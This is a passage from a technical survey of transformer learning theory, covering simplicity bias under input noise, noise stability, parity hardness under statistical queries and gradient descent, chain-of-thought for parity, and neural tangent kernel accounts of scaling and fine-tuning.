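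One can build a transformer by hand for any function with $\omega$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, all positive and all of degree $k$, where $\omega$ is at most the context length. The first attention layer averages the $k$ bits in each term. A feed-forward layer converts each average into a parity, and a second attention layer adds the parities with the right coefficients. Neighbouring averages differ by only $1/k$ but have opposite parities, so the feed-forward layer needs steeper slopes as $k$ grows. The sharpness of this construction is $O(\omega k^3)$.

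The bound on the expected loss of the noisy network has the form

$$\sigma^2\big(O(\omega k^3)+P\big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\left(\frac{O(k^3+\omega k\log^2 n)}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between inputs and $P$ limits how much the sharpness itself changes under the noise. More noise raises the first term and lowers the second.

The bound applies to an idealized learner that fits the training data with weights no larger and no sharper than those of the construction. Lintilhac and Shaikh state this as an assumption because minimizing a weighted sum of loss, size and sharpness could reduce one quantity while increasing another. In their experiments, trained transformers had smaller weights and lower sharpness than the construction, by about two orders of magnitude. The assumption is therefore plausible for these small tasks, but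 the theorem does not explain why gradient descent satisfies it.

For ten parities of two bits each on strings of 20 bits, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples if $P$ is measured instead of proved. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of different 20-bit strings. The smaller figure also uses the most favourable estimate of $\Sigma$, 0.01, from a range of 0.01 to 0.1, and the second term of the bound grows in proportion to $\Sigma$. A learner that knew the degree would have to find only 190 coefficients, and could do so from a few hundred noiseless examples.

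The theory predicts the trend in the generalization gap better than its size. In networks trained on functions of degree 1 to 5, the gap grew faster than linearly with degree, and faster still when the function had more terms. Training never converged on some functions of degree 5, and Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced them with new ones, so the measured gaps describe only functions that the network could fit.

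The same method gives an error bound for parity that grows exponentially with input length when the model answers directly, but only linearly when it writes out the running parity, because each step is then an XOR of two bits, which has degree 2. This supports the view that writing out the steps helps, although a large upper bound does not prove that answering directly must fail.

### When the bias selects the wrong function

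A preference for insensitive functions helps when wrong labels would otherwise lead a model to memorize, but it can hurt when the noise is in the inputs. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compute each label from a clean string, then flip each input bit with probability $p$ before training. They then test whether the model learns the original function and labels clean strings correctly.

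The best predictor for noisy strings may differ from the function that labeled the original strings. Suppose the three hidden bits of the AND are all 1 in the noisy string. The original bits were all 1 with probability $(1-p)^3$, which is below one half once $p$ exceeds about 0.206. Above that noise level, the best prediction is always 0, so a learner that minimizes its error on noisy data will not learn the AND.

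Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, since each is still the best predictor of its own noisy version. On sparse majorities of this kind, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels. Peters and colleagues prove that for a random function of many bits, the best predictor is less sensitive than the target on average. With $p=0.2$, its expected average sensitivity is about $0.34n$, compared with $0.5n$ for the target.

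They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five, six or seven of ten bits. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but generally failed on clean ones, and did worse as the gap in sensitivity between the target and the best noisy predictor widened. Having too few examples cannot explain the failure, because there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits and each model had 5,000 examples.

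These results alone do not show that the low-sensitivity bias is responsible, because a wider gap in sensitivity usually came with a wider gap in noisy error. Any learner that minimized its loss would therefore have moved away from the target. To separate the two effects, Peters and colleagues designed a function with almost the same noisy error as the best predictor but much higher sensitivity. Transformers still converged to the less sensitive function, while LSTMs failed by overfitting. Adding a reward for sensitivity to the loss let transformers learn the target, though only for a narrow range of reward sizes. This is the most direct evidence that the bias can determine which function transformers learn when the candidates fit almost equally well.

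In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) found a similar trade-off between transformers and feed-forward networks. Transformers handled noisy labels better but did poorly on parities of many bits even with plenty of data, whereas feed-forward networks improved steadily with more examples. The comparison does not isolate attention as the cause, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting.

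### From random bits to text

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure for language models. It does not extend naturally from bits to real-valued inputs, and it changes one input at a time. They propose noise stability, which perturbs all the inputs together. For bits, let $y$ be a copy of $x$ in which each bit is redrawn at random with probability $1-\rho$. Then

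$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2.$$

At $\rho=0.8$, the majority of three bits has stability 0.73 and their parity has stability 0.51. For real-valued inputs, Haris and colleagues add correlated Gaussian noise and replace the parities with Hermite polynomials, which play the same role. Average sensitivity is the slope of the stability curve at $\rho=1$, while noise stability also captures the effect of larger perturbations.

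Part of their empirical case is weaker than it looks. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, they measured the influence of each of 256 tokens by how strongly the output responds to small changes in the token's embedding. Five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. No function can have more than ten such tokens, because the shares add up to 1, so the count would fall below the 1,024 allowed by a theorem based on average sensitivity whatever the models had learned. The finding is still informative because at least five tokens reached the threshold, and so together carried at least half of the influence. The first and last tokens were the most influential, and every token had some influence.

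The comparison of bounds is more useful. In the stability formula, terms of degree $k$ or higher keep at most a fraction $\rho^k$ of their weight, so high stability limits how much weight they can have. For degrees of 15 and above, noise stability gave tighter limits than average sensitivity, by a factor of about two for BERT and nearly ten for RoBERTa. Both are upper limits, and a tighter one does not show which measure better predicts what a model will learn.

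Evidence from real text remains limited. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues studied non-Boolean functions and found only a correlation between lower sensitivity and both greater robustness and flatter minima. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in training text could prevent a model from learning exact arithmetic. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that natural data may not contain enough noise for the effect.

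The theorems about parity, majority and FIRST also average over uniformly random strings. A random string of words is almost always gibberish, so a model's average sensitivity on such strings may differ greatly from its sensitivity on sentences. In a sentence, changing one word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer, while many other changes make no difference.

Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With an added reward for noise stability, it reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. Without the reward, the model became steadily less stable during training, so ordinary training on text moved it towards more sensitive functions, whatever bias the architecture supplied. The faster training came from an explicit reward that counteracted this.

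## Parity and the limits of gradient descent

A learner can have enough examples to determine a rule and still be unable to find it in reasonable time. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner meets the PAC guarantee in time polynomial in the input length $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. A sparse parity is the XOR of $s$ input bits whose positions the learner doesn't know. Few examples are needed to determine it, and a transformer layer with small weights can compute it, but the positions are difficult to find.

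Suppose the label is the XOR of 20 hidden bits out of 400. There are about $2.8\times10^{33}$ ways to choose the 20 positions. A wrong choice matches each label with probability 1/2, so it matches all $m$ labels with probability $2^{-m}$, and 116 examples are enough to identify the right choice with 95% confidence. In general, about $s\log n$ examples are enough to find $s$ hidden bits out of $n$. But no computer could test $10^{33}$ choices one by one. A guess with 19 correct positions and one wrong one is right on exactly half of all inputs, like any other wrong guess, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

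### Statistical queries

In a statistical query, the learner picks a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives its average over the data distribution, accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Training on large batches roughly fits this model, because each gradient entry is an average over examples and is known only approximately.

With bits and labels again written as $\pm1$, the label is the product $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ over the hidden set $S$. For two different sets $S$ and $S'$, the product $\chi_S\chi_{S'}$ is the parity of the positions that belong to only one of them. This product equals 1 as often as $-1$, so its average is zero, and the two parities are called orthogonal.

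Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form $g(x)\,y$. The first part has the same average for every hidden set. The average of the second is the Fourier coefficient $\hat g(S)$, and the squares of all these coefficients add up to at most 1. So fewer than $1/\tau^2$ sets can have a coefficient larger than $\tau$ in absolute value. For all other sets, 0 is an acceptable answer to the second part. Each query may therefore rule out fewer than $1/\tau^2$ sets, and the learner needs more than about $\tau^2\binom{n}{s}$ queries. For fixed $\tau$ and $s$, this is of order $n^s$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this bound with the $s\log n$ examples.

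With $n=20$ and $s=3$ there are 1,140 triples, and 15 examples are enough for 95% confidence. At a tolerance of 1/2, a query may rule out only three triples, so the learner may need 380 queries. With 400 bits, 28 examples are enough (the general finite-class formula gave 39), but the learner may need 3.5 million queries.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a related theorem about whole gradients. If the gradient of the network's output has size at most $F$, then the gradient of the average squared loss has variance at most $F^2/\binom{n}{s}$ across the possible hidden sets of $s$ bits out of $n$. For 20 hidden bits out of 400, the typical difference is at most about $2\times10^{-17}F$, which is smaller than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic on numbers of size $F$. For three hidden bits, the limit is about $3\times10^{-4}F$,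 which a large enough batch can detect.

### What the bound assumes

The statistical-query bound is unconditional, but it covers only learners that work from approximate averages. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 400 unknowns. Each unknown is 1 if the corresponding position is one of the hidden bits and 0 otherwise. Slightly more than 400 examples are usually enough to determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about $400^3$, or 64 million, operations, however many bits are hidden.

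Stochastic gradient descent can also avoid the bound if it uses examples individually. Kim and Suzuki cite a proof that neural networks trained this way can solve parity in polynomial time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the networks behind such results unorthodox because they emulate other learning algorithms. The bound is therefore evidence about ordinary networks and training, but it doesn't limit every possible use of gradients.

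Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture that every algorithm then needs $n^{\Omega(s)}$ steps, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture. The proof by Joshi and colleagues that linear thresholds are hard to learn from final answers alone also depends on an assumption, that threshold circuits are hard to learn.

Many other hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Arguments that relied on the hypothesis no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. The statistical-query bound is unaffected because its proof uses only orthogonality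 and counting.

### Sudden success after gradual progress

Edelman and colleagues trained transformers to compute the XOR, or parity, of three hidden bits in strings of 10, 15 and 20 bits. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a long time, then fell abruptly as the models reached perfect accuracy. Training ran for 10,000 steps with a fresh batch of 2,048 strings at each step, or about 20 million examples in total, although 15 examples are enough to determine the rule for 20-bit strings. The researchers could not get a transformer to learn any parity on strings longer than 50 bits. By contrast, 200 examples were enough for a transformer to learn the AND of three bits in 400-bit strings.

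Barak and colleagues found similar transitions in many kinds of network, on problems with two to four hidden bits among 10, 20 or 30. With at least one learning rate, each kind learned the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Transformers were less robust and needed batches of at least 16 examples. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $s$, which is close to the statistical-query limit. The exponent was larger on larger problems.

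None of a million training runs found the hidden set almost immediately. Some would have if training were a random search, as the flat loss suggests, because each step would have the same chance of success. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues instead trace the progress to the gradient. Take five input bits, two of them hidden, and a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Its loss is minus the product of its output and the label. The gradient for weight $i$ is then

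$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge0\big]\Big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if most bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. If $i$ is one of the hidden positions, $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ is just the other hidden bit, and its correlation with the majority makes the gradient $-3/16$. If $i$ is irrelevant, the product contains three bits and the gradient is only $1/16$. A single neuron cannot compute the parity, but its first gradient already shows which positions matter.

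For larger problems, the gap between relevant and irrelevant positions is of order $n^{-(s-1)/2}$, so detecting it by averaging takes about $n^{s-1}$ examples. This is consistent with the query bound, which weakens as the tolerance shrinks.

A simplified network also explains the abrupt transition. It multiplies $s$ linear functions, each of which reads a separate block of the input containing one hidden bit. When the relevant weights are all equal to $w$, each grows at a rate of $w^{s-1}$. With $s=3$ the rate is $w^2$, so each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before. Accuracy stays near 50% until the relevant weights outweigh the rest, and by then most of the training time has passed. In experiments with ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight likewise grew steadily while accuracy was still flat.

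Their full convergence proof covers two-layer feed-forward networks with an even number of hidden bits, specially chosen initial weights and batch sizes of order $n^s$. For transformers, the account is based on the similar shape of the training curves.

### Staircases and leaps

A target can be easier to learn if it contains simpler terms that reveal some of the hidden positions. Compare

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4,$$

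where the positions are again unknown to the learner. Both functions depend on the same four bits and have degree 4. In the sum, the first term correlates with a single bit, so the gradient soon finds position 1. Once the network uses $x_1$, finding $x_2$ from the term $x_1x_2$ is about as easy as finding a single bit, and so on up the staircase. The product alone gives no such intermediate signal.

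Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap. The leap is the largest number of new positions that any term in a function's Fourier expansion introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a fully connected network trained on a fresh example at every step needs about $n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

| Function | Degree | Leap | Predicted steps |
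|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 4 | $n^3$ |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 2 | $n$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1 | $n$ |
| XOR of three hidden bits | 3 | 3 | $n^2$ |
| AND of three hidden bits | 3 | 1 | $n$ |

The AND has a leap of 1 because its expansion includes each of the three bits individually and every pair of them. At $n=400$, the XOR is about 400 times slower to learn than the AND according to the formula, ignoring constants, a difference that degree alone would not predict. Methods that keep their features fixed cannot use the staircase, and need on the order of $n^4$ examples for each of the first three functions.

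Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 100-bit inputs to learn a sum of four nested products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each product. The plateaus lasted roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps, as expected from the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

The upper bound on training time is still a conjecture for Boolean inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs with a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time. The conjecture also excludes certain exact combinations of coefficients, so it is not guaranteed to hold for any particular function, including AND. They also prove a matching lower bound of order $n^{\text{leap}}$ queries for learners that can query only correlations with the label. None of these theorems covers attention, but they are consistent with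 the large difference that Edelman and colleagues observed between AND and XOR.

### Parity with the steps shown

Chain-of-thought supervision can supply the intermediate signals that parity lacks. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of $s$ bits into a binary tree, so that each step is the parity of two earlier tokens. If the hidden positions are 3, 8, 11 and 14, the chain consists of $x_3x_8$, then $x_{11}x_{14}$, then the product of those two tokens. For 32 hidden bits out of 64, there are $1.8\times10^{18}$ possible sets of hidden positions, but at each of the 31 steps the model only has to find one pair among at most 4,371.

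Their one-layer transformer begins with equal attention to all earlier positions. Its feed-forward layer is fixed in advance and turns the average of two bits into their product, mapping 0 to $-1$ and both 1 and $-1$ to 1. The gradient for each step contains averages of the correct token multiplied by two earlier tokens. Each average is exactly 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for unrelated pairs, so the gradient is largest at the two correct positions. With slightly more than $n^2$ examples, a single large update moves every step's attention to the correct positions. Identifying the hidden set requires less data than this, so the advantage is in computation.

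The proof relies on teacher forcing. When the model instead generates its own steps during training, mistakes in early steps cause errors in later ones. Kim and Suzuki address this by running the model on extra unlabeled strings and setting its later outputs to zero until the earlier steps give informative results. Training then takes $\log_2 s$ updates for $s$ hidden bits, or five updates for 32 bits.

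They also prove that training on final answers alone is hard when $s$ grows in proportion to $n$. With exponentially many examples, no method that makes polynomially many gradient queries does noticeably better than always outputting 0. The result is much weaker for polynomial amounts of data. With about $n^{12}$ examples and gradients as accurate as in the positive result, they prove only that training needs more than about $n^{1/4}$ queries. Both results assume that an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradient, whereas the errors in real training come from rounding and sampling.

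The difference was clearer in Kim and Suzuki's experiments, which trained the model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits to compute the parity of 32 of the bits, without telling it which 32. Trained on answers alone, the model made no progress, and its outputs settled near 0, halfway between the two labels. Adding more layers did not help. When the loss included the intermediate steps, the model learned some of them but never the answer. Adding either teacher forcing or consistency checks was enough for it to solve the task.

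The trained model does not always have to write out the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a transformer with $\log_2 s$ layers in stages, so that its layers learn to compute the levels of the tree. The model can then compute the parity internally, with an error that shrinks rapidly as $n$ grows. Training still requires the intermediate steps, so gradient descent can need help to find a function that a transformer can compute in one pass.

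### Which algorithms a transformer can capture

Parity is hard to find but easy to compute. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask instead whether training favours algorithms with short running times. They consider tasks that make sense at every input size $n$, such as sorting a list. A transformer captures an algorithm if, for a small enough error rate $\delta$, it can pass the following test:

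1. Train it on a fixed number of examples, all of size at most $n_0$.
2. For a larger size $n$, fine-tune it on at most $C\log(n/n_0)$ further examples, where $C$ does not depend on $n$.
3. Check that it is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ on random inputs of size $n$.

The extra examples allow for technical problems with longer inputs, such as attention spread over more positions, but there are too few of them to relearn the task at each size.

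Heuristic complexity measures a task's difficulty. A task has heuristic complexity $n^k$ if, for every $\delta$, some program solves all but a fraction $\delta$ of random inputs in time proportional to $n^k$. The constant of proportionality may depend on $\delta$ in any way.

A transformer of fixed size takes about $n^2$ operations to process its input, so it cannot run a slower algorithm in one pass. An infinitely wide transformer could represent any function, but the theorem still limits what it can capture. In lazy training, where the network's internal features barely change, the trained network's output is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the $m$ training inputs. A computer can estimate each similarity by random sampling, using on the order of $n^3$ steps per sample. Each estimate needs a number of samples proportional to $m$, which grows only as $\log n$, so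 the whole calculation takes $O(n^3\log^2 n)$ steps. If the transformer has captured an algorithm, this calculation is itself a heuristic for the task, so the transformer cannot capture any task whose heuristic complexity is higher.

The limit falls to $n^2$ times a power of $\log n$ if a network of moderate width closely approximates the infinitely wide one, because an ordinary forward pass can then replace the sampling. Davidovich and Ringel assume this both for lazy training and for rich training, where the features change. Their supporting calculation is approximate and does not extend to the scaling they use for rich training. If the assumption holds, learning features may greatly reduce the number of examples needed without letting the network capture slower algorithms.

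In their experiments, the extra data needed at larger sizes grew no faster than logarithmically for sorting, finding a short pattern in a string, and copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a given token. The copying model started with sequences of 50 tokens and reached 10,000. Transformers did not capture shortest paths or minimum cuts in random graphs, where the extra data needed grew faster than linearly and even 40-layer networks failed.

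The bound does not explain the failures on graphs. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path in these graphs in about $n\log n$ steps, far below either limit. The graphs have about $n\log n$ edges, so a standard minimum-cut algorithm takes about $n^2\log n$ steps, which is also allowed. Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge that explaining the shortest-path results will require a more precise account of which low-complexity functions training favours. They suspect that the similarity function gives most of its weight to simple sparse functions that do not depend on the order of the inputs.

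## The neural tangent kernel: where training behaves like a fixed kernel

In their argument about lazy training, Davidovich and Ringel write the trained network as a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. When a network behaves this way, we can calculate what training will produce without training the network. The approximation works for much of fine-tuning, but not for pretraining.

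### Predicting from stored examples

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. It is the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ of two lists of features, and the rule $\phi$ that computes the features does not change during training. Kernel regression stores the $m$ training examples and predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i K(x,x_i).$$

Suppose example A has label 1, example B has label $-1$, each has similarity 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. Fitting both labels requires $\alpha_A+0.5\alpha_B=1$ and $0.5\alpha_A+\alpha_B=-1$, so $\alpha_A=2$ and $\alpha_B=-2$. A new input with similarity 0.7 to A and 0.4 to B gets the prediction $1.4-0.8=0.6$. In general, if $\mathbf K$ is the matrix of similarities between training inputs and $y$ is the list of labels, the coefficients are $\alpha=(\mathbf K+\sigma I)^{-1}y$. Setting $\sigma=0$ fits the labels exactly,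 and a larger $\sigma$ gives a smoother fit.

### From a network to a kernel

Let $\theta_0$ be a network's starting weights. As long as the weights $\theta$ stay close to them,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how strongly each of the $W$ weights affects the output at $x$. In this approximation it acts as a fixed list of features, and the corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

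$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

One step of gradient descent on example $x_i$ changes the weights by $-\eta\chi_i\nabla f(x_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\chi_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The output at any input $x$ therefore changes by about $-\eta\chi_iK(x,x_i)$. If the gradients keep their starting values, the trained network's output is $f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$, so training is kernel regression on the starting network's errors.

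A single neuron with two parameters shows this. Let $f(x)=a\max(0,x-b)$, with $a=1$ and $b=0$ at the start. The gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(x,-1)$ for positive $x$ and $(0,0)$ for negative $x$, so $K(x,x')=xx'+1$ if both inputs are positive and 0 otherwise. We train on one example, $x=1$ with label 1.2. The starting output is 1, so $\alpha=0.2/K(1,1)=0.1$. Since $K(2,1)=3$, the kernel predicts that the output at $x=2$ will rise from 2 to 2.3.

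This solution corresponds to $a=1.1$ and $b=-0.1$. With those parameters the actual neuron outputs 2.31, very close to the prediction. At $x=-0.05$, however, the kernel predicts that the output stays at 0, while the neuron outputs 0.055. The neuron's threshold has moved, so the neuron responds to inputs for which it used to output 0, a change that a fixed kernel cannot reproduce.

We can now add up the outputs of 10,000 such neurons, divide the sum by 100, and start half the neurons with $a=1$ and half with $a=-1$. The kernel is the same as before, but raising the output at $x=1$ by 0.2 moves each parameter by only 0.001. Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the NTK in 2018, showed that the kernel stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights. Training near this limit is called lazy, and training in which the gradients change enough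 to give the network new features is called rich.

### Attention at infinite width

Attention makes the infinite-width limit harder to derive. All the entries in a head's output depend on the same attention weights, which stay random however wide the head is, so the entries never become independent. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output still approaches a Gaussian distribution if the number of heads also goes to infinity, and derived the NTK for this case. An earlier method divided the attention scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. With independent random queries and keys, all the scores then tend to zero as $d_k$ grows, and attention becomes a plain average.

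The resulting kernels were much less accurate than the best trained networks. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the NTK with attention classified 86.09% of test reviews correctly. Linear regression on the average word vector reached 84.98%, and the best models of the time reached 97.4%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, attention raised the best NTK accuracy only from 79.71% to 80.10%.

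### Eigenvalues and the order of learning

A fixed kernel determines which patterns a network learns first. For the single neuron above and the inputs 1 and 2, the kernel matrix is

$$\mathbf K=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 6.85 and 0.146. The larger eigenvalue belongs to changes that move both outputs in the same direction, and the smaller one to changes that move them in opposite directions. For the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. With $\eta=0.1$, ten steps reduce the shared error to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting size, while 86% of the opposing error remains.

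The number of examples has a similar effect, because a kernel learner needs more data to learn patterns with small eigenvalues. Suppose the $k$-th pattern accounts for a share of the target proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and $m$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $m$ patterns. The remaining error is then proportional to $m^{-a}$, a power law. With $a=0.1$, ten times as much data lowers the error by 21%.

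This explanation is attractive because the losses of language models also follow approximate power laws in the amount of data and the number of weights. But Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that it offers limited guidance, because a spectral calculation needs the features in advance and language models learn features of syntax and meaning during training.

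### Scaling laws from properties of the data

Other accounts predict the exponent from the data without using a kernel. Havrilla and Liao, in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, assume that the inputs lie on a curved surface of low dimension $d$, even if each input is a long list of numbers. To approximate a function on such a surface to within $\varepsilon$, if its slope is bounded, one can divide the surface into about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells. A network with $W$ weights therefore has a squared approximation error of about $W^{-2/d}$. Its estimation error is about $W/m$. Setting the two equal gives $W=m^{d/(2+d)}$ and a total error of

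$$m^{-2/(2+d)}.$$

They tested the prediction by training 125-million-weight language models on web text, database code and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. The predictions for model size were less accurate.

An error of 0.02 is large compared with the differences between the datasets. The dimension is also hard to measure. Havrilla and Liao estimated it from the final-layer vectors of a trained transformer and got values from 12.9 to 20.0, depending on the model, the data and the length of the text. For that range, the formula gives exponents from 0.13 down to 0.09. The account also takes these vectors as given, although a transformer must first learn them.

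The two formulas can also predict one exponent from the other without estimating $d$. For the GPT-2 series, the exponent for model size implies a data exponent of 0.070, while the measured value was 0.095. For Chinchilla, a 2022 series from Google DeepMind, the predicted data exponent is 0.25 and the measured value is 0.28.

Cagnetta and colleagues start from statistics of the text itself. Suppose that the correlation between tokens $r$ positions apart falls as $r^{-\beta}$. With $m$ training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $m^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about $m^{1/(2\beta)}$. Suppose also that knowing the previous $r$ tokens brings the uncertainty about the next token to within $r^{-\gamma}$ of its minimum. The part of the loss that more data can remove then falls as

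$$m^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The measured values for TinyStories were $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which predict 0.141. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions, and no parameters were fitted to those curves. Estimating $\gamma$ required trained models, but different architectures gave similar values.

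The experiments only covered distances of a few tens of tokens, far below the context lengths of current models. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the correlations it can detect, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for kernel methods. The exponents vary between studies too, and Havrilla and Liao measured no more than 0.15 on TinyStories. Each study's predictions fit its own curves better than they would fit the other's.

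### Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well, so small changes may be enough. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023) with RoBERTa-base, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They computed the NTK at the pretrained weights and compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning on 14 language tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance.

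| Task | Kernel, 16 per label | Fine-tuning, 16 per label | Kernel, 64 per label | Fine-tuning, 64 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 88.3% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 84.7% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 82.1% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 56.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 93.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 77.3% |

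Similar accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning works like a kernel, since two different procedures can do equally well. Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests. The thresholds are lenient, and nearly every task passed the stability test, including several that failed the linearity test.

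The prompt mattered a great deal. For sentiment tasks, it adds "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible", so the new task resembles pretraining. On tasks where the kernel and fine-tuning differed by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, they differed by up to 16 points when fine-tuning used a new output layer and no prompt. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning is approximately linear if the pretrained model is wide enough and can already solve the prompted task almost perfectly. They attribute the failure on TREC to its prompt, which is just a colon.

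The entailment tasks, which test whether one sentence implies another, do not fit this explanation well. RoBERTa did much better than chance on SNLI before fine-tuning, yet the kernel failed there. On RTE, the model started near chance, but the kernel matched fine-tuning.

Where the approximation holds, it helps explain why a model with over 100 million weights can learn from 32 examples without overfitting badly. The change in each output is a combination of at most 32 similarities, however many weights the model has. The approximation also helps explain why LoRA can work, even though it restricts the update of each weight matrix to a low rank. At the start of training, LoRA in effect uses a random projection of the full gradient. If the rank is high enough, this projection nearly preserves inner products, so the kernel hardly changes.

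In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) use the kernel's eigenvalues to predict which tasks need more data. If the $k$-th eigenvalue falls as $k^{-2b}$, their bound on the squared error falls as $m^{-2b/(2b+1)}$. For GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, they estimated $b$ from 100 examples of each task and got 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for detecting paraphrases and 0.51 for RTE. The model learned the tasks in that order, as predicted. The prediction was also right for three tasks that score the similarity of sentences.

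The differences in $b$ are too small to explain the differences in learning speed. With ten times as much data, the bound falls to 28% of its previous value for Amazon reviews and to 31% for RTE. The ranking could also reflect other differences in task difficulty. The proof requires the pretrained weights to be close to their random starting values, so it assumes that pretraining was lazy too.

### Making fine-tuning more linear

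One can also encourage lazy training directly. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the distance the weights move below a constant divided by $\lambda$, whereas their bound on that distance without it grows with training time. They then bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

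Their experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and to classify sentiment (SST-2).

| Task | Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance the weights moved | Difference from the linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59% |
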